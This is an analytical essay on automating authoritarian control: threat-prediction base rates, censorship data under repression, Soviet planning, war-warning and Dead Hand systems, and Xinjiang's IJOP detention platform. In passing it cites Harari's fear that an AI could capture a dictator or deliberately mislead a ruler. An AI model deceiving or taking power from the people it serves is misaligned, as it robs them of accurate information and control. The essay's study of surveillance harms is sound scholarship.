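The order is an inference that can be tested against what governments have bought and installed. If rulers automated promotions before benefits, for example, that would suggest distrust of officials matters more to them than good data or quick feedback.

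The Golden Shield offers a first, weak check of these theories. Its first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. Street cameras followed in the late 2000s, and face recognition came later. An official in Sichuan told Xu in 2015 that when a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The alert applied a fixed rule to plentiful data, and its mistakes affected people with little power. But the order in which these tools arrived also reflects which technology was available at the time, and a police project cannot show whether courts or ministries would have automated sooner.

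How much a ruler distrusts the clerks who handle licences and benefits may depend on what he wants them to do. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) points out that civil administrators often join the public service to help their communities, have no training in repression and usually gain nothing from it. They may process pensions reliably but hesitate to cut off a dissident's pension. Software would remove that hesitation, so a ruler who wanted to withhold benefits as punishment would have a stronger reason to automate them. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats automating officials' discretionary decisions as one way advanced AI could upset the balance between state power and individual liberty.

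Budgets and promotions are also harder to automate because a ruler uses them to reward his supporters. Archival research cited in Egorov and Sonin's handbook chapter suggests that even the allocation of cars to mid-level officials in the Soviet Union was mainly a way to buy loyalty. If a formula gave the best posts to the best administrators, the ruler could no longer use those posts to reward loyalty.

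An automated system for appointments might also choose people the ruler does not want. The same chapter describes Mattingly's study of 12,000 appointments in China's army, which found that the regime favours political loyalty over combat experience when it worries more about domestic threats than foreign ones. A system could rank officers by loyalty instead, but it would need data on what they really think, which they have every reason to hide. Rulers may therefore let software draw up shortlists long before they let it make appointments.

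### Why the army is the hardest case

Command of force is hard to place in any order of automation. There is little data on how soldiers behave during a coup, and a ruler may learn that the system has failed only when it acts against him. But command of force is also where people threaten him most, and a ruler who expects his guards to abandon him might prefer even a poor system to them.

The ruler would give up some protection, though, because a plotter with access to the software might no longer have to recruit officers who could refuse or inform on him. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so the plotter might need to control only a fraction of the forces.

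Someone has to maintain the system that commands the guard, and Egorov and Sonin's model suggests why that person could threaten the ruler. An engineer who can decide whether the system obeys in a crisis has little doubt about what will happen if he betrays the ruler. He resembles a lieutenant with a competence of 1. The last part of the formula is then zero, so he will betray the ruler for any reward above his wage. The comparison is loose because the model is about false reports rather than sabotage. But the ruler would again have to choose between an able engineer who could take over the system and a loyal but less able one who might not notice if somebody else did.

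A ruler could take the less drastic step of automating surveillance of the officers and leaving command with them. The alert systems that track a petitioner's train tickets could also track a colonel's travel, phone calls and bank account. This would probably come before automated command, because it uses tools the police already have and avoids putting the troops under a single system. Whoever ran the alerts could still ruin an innocent general, but would need armed people to carry out the arrest.

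## Why prediction fails when dissent is rare and people are afraid

Software can follow a fixed rule, such as alerting the police when a blacklisted petitioner buys a train ticket. Rulers also want it to identify people who will turn against them but are not yet on any list. It is much worse at this, partly because active dissidents are rare and partly because frightened people hide what they think.

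### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts threats usually gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it raises an alert. A lower threshold helps the police catch more real opponents but also leads them to bother more harmless people, and a higher one does the opposite. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that both errors weaken a regime. People the police wrongly accuse become resentful and learn that obedience doesn't protect them. Opponents the system misses can organise while the ruler believes all is calm.

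If officers must check every alert before anyone acts on it, alerts pile up and the ruler loses the speed that made automation attractive. Suppose the system flags 10,000 people. If a proper check takes an hour per person, about five officers would need a year to finish. At 20 seconds per person, the time analysts reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, one officer could finish in a week and a half but could barely examine each case.

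Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to tighten their systems at sensitive moments and loosen them abruptly after a backlash. Their main example is China's sudden retreat from zero-covid controls in 2022, but the example fits only loosely because the government dropped much of the policy rather than adjusting a threshold.

The threshold also gives power to whoever sets it. A technician who lowers it from 90 to 85 may add thousands of people to a watch list without naming any of them. A minister who saw only the longer list could not tell whether the threshold had changed or dissent had risen.

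### Ten threats in a million people

Much of the difficulty comes from the base rate, the share of people who really are threats. If a system scans a million people, ten of whom are threats, and is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocent people, it will flag almost all of the ten. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

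In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats that the system catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the share of flags that are correct is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For half the flags to be correct, *f* has to be about as small as *b*, which here means flagging one innocent person in 100,000. The two ways to get closer to that are a better system and a second check.

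| System | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate on both groups | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99% accurate on threats, 99.99% on innocent people | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% accurate, then an independent 99% check | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% accurate, then a 99% check that shares half of its false alarms | 9.8 | 5,050 | 0.2% |
| 99.99% accurate on innocent people, then an independent 99% check | 9.8 | 1 | 91% |

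An independent second check helps as much as making the first system a hundred times less likely to flag an innocent person, but only if the two make different mistakes. If both rely on phone and bank records, both will probably flag a charity worker who often phones abroad, meets strangers and carries cash, so the second check adds nothing. An officer who sees the first system's score before deciding isn't fully independent either, because of automation bias.

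### Whether better AI would solve the problem

More powerful AI can lower *f*, and the table shows how much difference that makes, even though the formula stays the same. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they argue that more powerful AI will never solve the calibration problem because no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. They are right that every threshold still trades one error against the other. But in the last row the ruler flags about one innocent person and has less than a one-in-five chance of missing any of the ten threats, which most rulers could accept.

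Even the worst system in the table is useful for some purposes. Police who picked people at random would find one threat in every 100,000, but they would find one in every 1,000 among the people the system flags. A force with enough officers to watch 10,000 people could watch nearly all ten threats.

How much false alarms harm the regime depends on what the police do next. If the police only open files on 10,000 wrongly flagged people, nobody may notice, but arresting them would anger many families. The mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest that some rulers will accept even that anger. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, a very repressive ruler sends out the security forces anyway, so false alarms would hardly matter to such a ruler. False alarms will therefore weaken some regimes more than others.

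A harder problem for the ruler is finding out how accurate the system is. To be 95% confident that it flags fewer than one innocent person in 100,000, engineers would have to test it on about 300,000 people known to be harmless and get no false alarms. If they tested it on ten known threats and it caught all ten, they could be 95% confident only that it catches more than about 74% of such people. Once the police detain someone for what he might do, he also has no chance to prove the prediction wrong.

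### Known faces and unknown dissidents

Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI is good at confirming someone's identity when the state already has a suspect, but they call picking unknown suspects out of millions a different kind of task. The base rate matters in both tasks, however. If cameras look for ten wanted people among a million metro passengers and are right 99% of the time, most of their alarms will be false too.

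But an officer can check each of those alarms fairly independently in a minute by looking at the passenger's papers. Engineers can also measure the cameras' error rate, because there is a correct answer to whose face it is. No document shows whether a student will join a protest next spring, and the student may not know either.

Suppose ten neighbours all privately dislike the government. One would protest alone. The second and third would each join if two others were already protesting, the fourth if three were, and so on up to the tenth, who would need to see nine. On an ordinary day one person protests and the rest stay at home. Then a price rise annoys the second neighbour just enough that she will join a single protester. That makes two, which is enough for the third, and each new protester brings in the next until all ten are in the street. Software monitoring them the day before would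 have correctly identified only one dissident, even though all ten would soon be protesting.

### What frightened people leave out of the data

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for what happens when social or political pressure leads people to publicly express views they don't hold. This misleads rulers and can also spoil the data their software learns from. A program that learns to censor needs examples of criticism of the government, and the more a government represses, the fewer examples the program will have. The political scientist Eddie Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an early abstract, which the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces.

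Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo (Farrell 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). To approximate what real censors use, he scored the posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially during political crises, when people start saying what they had kept to themselves. Adding more data from the same censored source barely improved accuracy, but adding Twitter posts by Chinese speakers, which China's censors could not delete, improved it significantly.

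This is good evidence that repression makes automated censorship work less well, at least for the kind of model Yang used. It is weaker evidence about predicting revolts, because recognising a hostile post is a different task from guessing who will act.

Censorship can also change what a model learns about the meaning of words. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on two Chinese-language encyclopedias. Word embeddings represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it. Those trained on Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, linked concepts such as democracy and collective action with very different adjectives than those trained on Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. Baidu Baike is about twenty times larger, according to figures in Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), so it can easily outweigh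 Wikipedia in a model's training data.

A government could correct its data for censorship if it knew how much its censors deleted. If they always deleted half of all complaints about pensions, an analyst could double the number that remained. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows that such corrections work when the rates of distortion are known. In China these rates are hard to know because officers issue censorship orders largely ad hoc and platforms do not fully comply. The government also cannot count the posts that people were too afraid to write.

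Foreign data may help less than Yang's result suggests. Law (2026) points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people in China use puns and coded phrases that may not appear on Western platforms, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the censored data. Both findings could be true, since foreign posts might improve an AI censor without making it good. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors have less coded language to learn from.

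Large language models may get round part of the problem. They are trained on a great deal of political argument, and an operator can describe a new slogan to them in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. Chinese developers seem to be working on this. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content with prompts that instruct AI models. Still, somebody has to notice the slogan first. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. The censors had not foreseen the subject. They reacted quickly, but they suppressed Chinese posts about it only after the posts had surged, according to Law.

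A censorship system can also be useful to a government even if it doesn't judge each post well. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined a system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

### Missing feedback and doctored numbers

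Harari now stresses how easily an AI could capture a dictator, but in 2018 he argued that AI might turn a dictatorship's concentration of information from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that information is useful to a government only if it can discover its own mistakes. They compare governments to machine-learning systems, which improve by guessing and then learning which guesses failed. In a democracy, elections, newspapers and protests provide much of that correction, though imperfectly. An autocracy suppresses them, so mistakes can last longer and lead to more mistakes.

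Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but the police start with 60 officers in the first and 40 in the second, and each officer makes one arrest a month. Software that learns from the arrests will rate the first district one and a half times as dangerous and recommend keeping the same split of officers. Next month's arrests will seem to confirm the rating. If the software sends extra officers wherever arrests are highest, the gap will grow. This can happen in a democracy too, but there the people in the first district have some chance of getting the error noticed.

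Software that deletes online complaints has a similar drawback, because the ruler loses a warning about failing policies. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study which speculated that China had been slow to delete such complaints because its leaders found them useful.

Officials distort the data as well. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that they may suppress alerts when the centre demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance. China built an online disease-reporting system after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials punished a doctor who had warned of it and kept reporting no new cases until important political meetings were over. Beijing had the technology to learn of the outbreak early, but the people entering the data had reasons to hide it. In Xi's campaign against rural poverty, some officials moved poor villagers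 into city apartments to improve the figures. AI that learned from such figures would reproduce the distortions and might make them look more scientific.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims and welcomed Yang's paper as a proper test. But Yang tested censorship, and nobody has yet shown a national leader making worse decisions because a machine repeated his own beliefs back to him.

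Autocrats have other ways to learn what people think, such as petitions and opinion polls that only officials may read. David Yang (2024), in *China: Autocracy 2.0*, argues that modern China has used its bureaucracy, economic incentives and technology to succeed in a "high-information environment". It is therefore risky to assume that every repressive government knows almost nothing about public opinion.

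### Behaviour that is harder to fake

A ruler may not need honest opinions if he can watch what people do. Phones record where they go, payment records show what they buy, and cameras capture whom they meet. Faking a year of train journeys is much harder than praising the president every day. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of software that flags a change in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, grants that AI gives autocrats "unprecedented powers of surveillance" but says the limit is enforcement, which still depends on people.

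This reply is partly right, because such records show where a person was much better than social media posts do, but they don't show why. The US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate data for "suspicious" driving patterns, and Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, describes how an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states because the software had flagged her driving. The record of her route may have been accurate. To learn which routes indicate a threat, software needs examples of people who turned out to be threats, and the police mostly have examples of those they caught.

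People also change their behaviour once they know which signals the police look for. They leave their phones at home or meet in person. But this slows organising, so a ruler benefits even when the software no longer finds anyone. Surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organise anonymously, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo.

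Behavioural records might help a ruler most against his own elite, where plotters are more common than in the general population. If 10 of 500 senior officers are plotting, a system that is right 99% of the time will flag nearly all ten and only about five innocent officers, so about two thirds of its flags will be correct. Reaching 99% would be very hard, though, because there are few past plots to learn from. The officers being watched would also include the heads of the services that keep the records, who are better placed than anyone to alter those records.

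## Soviet attempts at automated planning, warning and retaliation

The Soviet Union ran into several of these problems decades before machine learning. Its scientists planned a computer network to run the economy. The KGB, its main intelligence service, built a computer model to warn of a nuclear attack, and the armed forces built a system that could retaliate if the leaders were dead. All of these were designed to follow rules written by people, but officials still decided what data went in and, in one case, whether the system was built at all.

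### OGAS and the ministries

Soviet planners set targets for the whole economy using figures that factories and ministries sent to Moscow. In the early 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who led the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began promoting the All-State Automated System (OGAS), a computer network that would do much of this work. He wanted it to connect tens of thousands of computer centres and coordinate hundreds of thousands of workers, managers and administrators in real time, according to a passage quoted on the forum MetaFilter.

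The Soviet Union never built OGAS, Viktor Glushkov's proposed national computer network for managing the economy. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, blames infighting between institutions rather than technological backwardness, since the Soviet armed forces had working networks. According to getAbstract's summary of an essay by Peters, the army had opposed an earlier idea for a public network because it did not want to share its computers with civilians. In 1970 Glushkov failed to persuade the leadership to fund OGAS. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan, partly because a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, stood to control the network. Ministries went on to build their own computer systems, many of which could not exchange data.

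Economic ministries were free to pursue their own interests and so could actively resist reforms such as OGAS, according to a piece on the blog CaMP Anthropology. Officials had good reason to resist. Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year but its manager reports a capacity of 100 to get an easy target. The ministry above may know this and keep quiet because it has targets too. If the manager typed in the figures, a network would only send the false number to Moscow faster. But a network that automatically recorded deliveries of steel and engines would expose the unreported capacity.

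Fear of exposure was probably not the only motive, since a minister who fights over which agency will own a network may want it for himself. Peters's point about military networks shows only that Soviet engineers could connect computers, not that they could have run an economy with them. Still, the one-party state's failure to make its own ministries cooperate fits the prediction that rulers will automate budgets and plans late, because the officials who supply the data have the most to lose.

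### How RYAN scored the Soviet Union

The KGB had more success with a computer system that threatened no ministry. In the late 1970s, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power with the United States without a computer model. The resulting system was called RYAN, after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the US president. The US government declassified it in 2015 with some passages blacked out. The board's staff interviewed more than 75 American and British officials but had no access to Soviet archives.

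According to the board, the model went into use in 1979 and combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, political and economic strength. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received a monthly report.

The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it became decisively stronger. They thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 but preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it had dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

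The gap between 45 and 40 was small. The score would have dropped to 40 if American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, or if analysts had changed the weights enough to lower their estimate of Soviet power by 11%. Nobody could test the weights, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB reportedly chose factors that had seemed decisive in the Second World War.

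A partly censored passage of the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo made plans based on the score, and did not know how much it influenced the leaders. It suspected that they took the model seriously because almost all of them had trained as engineers. This is a guess, though people can mistake a doubtful judgement for a measurement when it is given as a single number.

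### Officers who reported what they did not believe

RYAN also became a worldwide search for signs of an imminent attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made this its top priority in 1981. Among other things, officers abroad had to watch for unusual movements of money, gold, jewellery and rare paintings. In February 1983 Moscow ordered its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

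None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close, according to the copy of the review released by the National Archives. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The officers sent alarming reports anyway because Moscow kept asking for them. The station reported a local campaign for blood donors because it matched an item on the list, and in March 1984 headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. That month the station also took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Officers usually left out their sources, so readers in Moscow could not tell that the information came from a newspaper.

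The London officers supplied bad news because their superiors rewarded it, unlike Wintrobe's frightened subordinates, who hide bad news from a ruler. The board described a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports, which worried them further. Some of this evidence comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain.

A long list of warning signs will produce false alarms even if every officer is honest. The historian Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the final list had 292 indicators. If each independently had a 1% chance of appearing for an innocent reason in a given fortnight, the chance of at least one appearing would be 1 − 0.99²⁹², or about 95%. Reports from several capitals could also seem to confirm each other only because the officers were all working from the same list.

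### How close 1983 came to war

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviets reacted more strongly than usual. They put their air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, but found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". It concluded that the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", and criticised 1984 intelligence estimates that had dismissed the danger.

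The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021) supports the view that the danger was real. It cites intercepted signals showing that one Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, an American general who saw signs of the alert, decided not to raise his own side's alert level.

Miles argues that there was no near miss. The East German and Czechoslovak files he cites show that officers in both countries understood the exercise and that the East Germans knew its script in advance. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the board thought it ended by 11 November. Leaders who feared that the exercise would turn into a real attack would hardly have ended the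 alert that day.

He also argues that RYAN could not have caused a panic because it was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German counterpart that the central decisions about it had not yet been made, and the list of indicators was not final until 1986. East Germany's security service, the Stasi, was still consulting KGB experts about the system in August 1984 (Stasi 1984). This evidence is hard to reconcile with the board's account of a model in use since 1979. The two accounts could both be right if the KGB was running an early model of the balance of power while still designing the system for detecting an imminent attack.

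Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, sides with Miles and warns against using American documents to judge what another government believed. Miles has better evidence about the Politburo's thinking, but the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and former Soviet officials may have had reasons to play down the danger. The two sides are also partly arguing about different things, since nuclear-armed aircraft on alert can be dangerous even when the Politburo is calm.

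Six weeks earlier, on 26 September 1983, a year-old Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the General Staff, the top military command, accepted his view at once. Miles infers from this that commanders did not expect an attack and had limited confidence in their own technology. Automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, would have been far more dangerous that night than their distrust was.

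### Perimeter and its duty officers

The Soviet military did trust automation with retaliation, at least under certain conditions. Its system, Perimeter, is better known as the Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends part of the codes that unlock the missiles to a radio station near Moscow, which switches the system on.
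2. Equipment at the station checks whether it is still in contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons are exploding nearby.
3. If contact breaks and it detects explosions, it assembles a launch order and transmits it to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets launch automatically. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the country, which fire without any action by their local crews.

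The military tested this chain on 13 November 1984. A command rocket launched from Kapustin Yar relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

Accounts differ on how much the people at the station decided. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. In David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but rejected it, and left the final decision to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. According to Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, three officers were on duty when the system entered service in 1985. Whatever the officers' role, the crews at the missiles could no longer refuse to launch. If the officers had to decide, they could have prevented a launch by doing nothing. If they only followed a procedure, the General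 Staff had in effect made the decision earlier, when it switched the system on.

The leaders wanted such a system because a sudden strike might kill them before they could respond. Probably no more than three politicians could authorise a launch, according to the board, and they might have had ten minutes to do so. Soviet planners calculated that American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut Moscow's warning time to about eight minutes. They seem to have overestimated the missile's range, which was too short to reach Moscow. The leaders were also old and ill, and three died in office between November 1982 and March 1985.

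A government can authorise its generals to launch if the capital is destroyed. The United States did so, according to Blair, with "less technical gadgetry but more distribution of launching authority". The Soviet leadership kept the codes at the centre and automated much of the chain below. This contrast is only limited evidence that a dictatorship trusts machines more than generals, because the United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* describes the two systems as very similar, based on the few details that are public.

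Two people familiar with Perimeter said it was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too early, according to a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Without it, a leader who saw a possible attack on the radar would have to fire at once or risk losing the chance. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the alarm was false, because retaliation would follow even if he died. The secrecy around the system fits this explanation, since a system the Americans did not know about could not deter them, but it also fits a simple wish to strike back.

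RAND treats a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear war. The system checked for both a loss of contact and signs of an explosion, but an accidental explosion at the command post could produce both by cutting communication lines and shaking the seismic sensors.

### What carries over to machine learning

A modern version of RYAN could read British newspapers directly instead of depending on officers in London who wanted to satisfy their superiors, and a language model would probably recognise a blood drive as routine. But there would still be no surprise nuclear attack to train it on. If engineers trained it on headquarters' reactions instead, it would learn to rank reports of blood drives highly, because headquarters liked the one about blood donors.

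Written rules were also easier to check than trained models are. Perimeter's designers could list the conditions for a launch and test each sensor separately, but engineers cannot list everything that might lead a large neural network to raise an alarm.

None of the Soviet systems had aims of its own, so their history cannot show whether an AI would deliberately mislead a ruler, as Harari fears. The errors came from people and the data they supplied. Better software would not remove the rivalry between ministries that stopped OGAS. A ruler who wanted one AI system for the whole government would have to choose a ministry to run it, and the others would have a reason to hold back their data.

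## Leaked files and software from Xinjiang's policing system

Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) sent police officers and village officials lists of people to investigate, whereas the KGB's computer model sent its results to the Politburo. The IJOP gathered data on everyone in the region and flagged people who matched patterns the authorities considered suspicious. Many of those people then disappeared into camps. This is the best-documented case of machine output leading to detention, because outsiders have obtained the app that officers used, official bulletins, lists of detainees and a supplier's emails.

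Xinjiang's police began posting procurement notices for the platform in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). The main supplier was a subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor. Kang (2025) reported for the Associated Press that a smaller Chinese company, Landasoft, provided software that powered the platform. How the companies divided the work is unclear.

### How a flag led to a detention

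The clearest account of the procedure is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the police app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see what the app required officers to do but not how the central system selected targets.

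The data came from cameras, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. Petrol stations recorded number plates and made drivers swipe their identity cards. Officials visiting people's homes also recorded details such as blood types and whether someone often avoided using the front door.

If a woman filled up her brother's car, the mismatch between her identity card and the car's registered owner could alone raise a flag. The platform then sent an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone. The officer had to find out why she was driving the car and choose a reason from a menu, such as that she had borrowed or rented it. For a household that used too much electricity, the menu included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation".

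The officer also had to report whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation. Some missions required much more information, including bank details, relatives' names and whether the person used any of 51 suspect internet tools, such as WhatsApp.

According to Kang, administrators then questioned people, calculated their risk scores and chose whom to detain. They often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur. China's constitution requires prosecutors or courts to approve every arrest, but neither seems to have taken part.

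This procedure is at the second of the four degrees of delegation, where software flags cases and an officer decides. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the authorities could flag people "often without any human decision-maker involved". That may be true of the flags, but the leaked files mostly describe officials deciding on detention. Checkpoints came closest to an exception, because the app could show officers an instruction to arrest someone immediately. It does not show who or what issued the instruction.

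### The people on the Aksu list

Human Rights Watch (2020) later analysed a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang. The spreadsheet dates from around late 2018 and gives a short reason for each detention. The entry for one woman, "Ms. T", mentions "links to sensitive countries" and four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, timed to the second. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered.

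Other people were on the list because they had repeatedly switched off their phones or travelled without telling officials. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. No sensor could have recorded that at the time, so the information must have come from old files or from people.

The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for detaining only about 10% of the detainees, and did not accuse even these people of violence. About four in five of that group were listed because of a connection to someone else. Only about 2% of all the detainees, roughly 40 people, were listed for downloading or sharing extremist material themselves.

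The list is good evidence that the police detained people for lawful behaviour. But researchers cannot calculate an error rate from it, because it omits everyone whom the platform flagged but officials left alone.

### One week in June 2017

A different leak, the China Cables, does include the number of people flagged. The ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published it in November 2019, and it contains four bulletins about the platform. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) records that the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures from 19 to 25 June 2017.

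| What happened to them | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" (the camps) | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials locked up 16,389 people, or 67% of those flagged. The share rises to 87% if we leave out the people they were temporarily unable to detain.

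The bulletin has no category for people whom officials cleared. Officials may have cleared some of the 419, but probably none in Kashgar, the prefecture with two thirds of the names. There, they sent 11,165 people to the camps, put 1,033 under surveillance and were unable to detain 4,156. Those three groups account for all 16,354 people flagged in Kashgar.

Officials locked up 92% of flagged people in Hotan, 68% in Kashgar, 58% in Aksu and 32% in Kizilsu. These percentages are approximate, because the prefecture totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the overall figure. But errors of that size cannot explain the gap between Hotan and Kizilsu. Either local officials had real discretion, or the platform flagged different kinds of people in different places.

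The bulletin also lists six problems with the checks. For example, some people had moved away, others were using dead people's identity papers, and public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". The list doesn't mention the platform flagging the wrong people. The bulletin seems to allow an official with a clean record to settle the matter by writing a guarantee, while students were to receive "criticism and education guidance". People with some standing got gentler treatment, which fits the prediction that rulers automate first where mistakes harm people who cannot retaliate.

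### Why officials seldom overruled the platform

Quotas probably explain much of the high detention rate. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every locality eventually had an arrest quota, and that officers began arresting drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Six former officers and administrators also described quotas to Kang.

Suppose a township must detain 60 people in a week. The platform sends 90 names, and officers can find 70 of them. To meet the quota, they can clear at most ten, even if more than ten have convincing explanations. The detention rate would then depend mostly on the quota rather than the evidence.

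The burden of proof had a similar effect. According to the ICIJ, the leaked documents called for detention in almost every case unless officials could rule out suspicion. An officer who confirmed that a woman had received a call from abroad could still hardly prove that she was loyal, so the officer's agreement with the platform was weak evidence that she was dangerous.

Officers were also afraid to disagree. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie". When the IJOP flagged the pharmacist Parida Qabylqai for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, her boss at first thought it was a mistake. He checked by looking her up on the same platform, found her name and concluded that she would end up in the camps.

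Yet some officials quietly protected people, or at least saved themselves work. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said colleagues later began asking leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they might ask whether he had been working in the fields, and record that everything was fine as soon as he said yes. The app scored officials on the tasks they completed, so a false report could look as good as a careful one. Leaders who relied on these reports would have greatly overestimated how many people officials had checked.

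Police files from Ürümqi, the regional capital, show that police could make a real check, but that it did not always help the person being checked. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021) describes an order from the IJOP to investigate a chat group offering free travel. The police rounded up one man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and had the neighbourhood monitor him. In a separate case, they cleared a young woman whose school friend had gone to study at Stanford.

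The platform did not reduce the number of people the government relied on. Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers for the crackdown and, from 2014, sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. Each flag gave them more work. The software did help the government supervise them, because the app recorded officers' locations with each submission and let superiors follow their progress.

### How much of this was AI

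Parts of the system did use machine learning. The police app could compare a face with an identity photo, using software from the Chinese company Face++. Officers in one Ürümqi precinct ran 935 of these checks in one week of 2018, according to The Intercept.

But many of the flags required only simple database searches. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed an account on the same identity card three or more times. Its *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. A database could have produced either list decades earlier.

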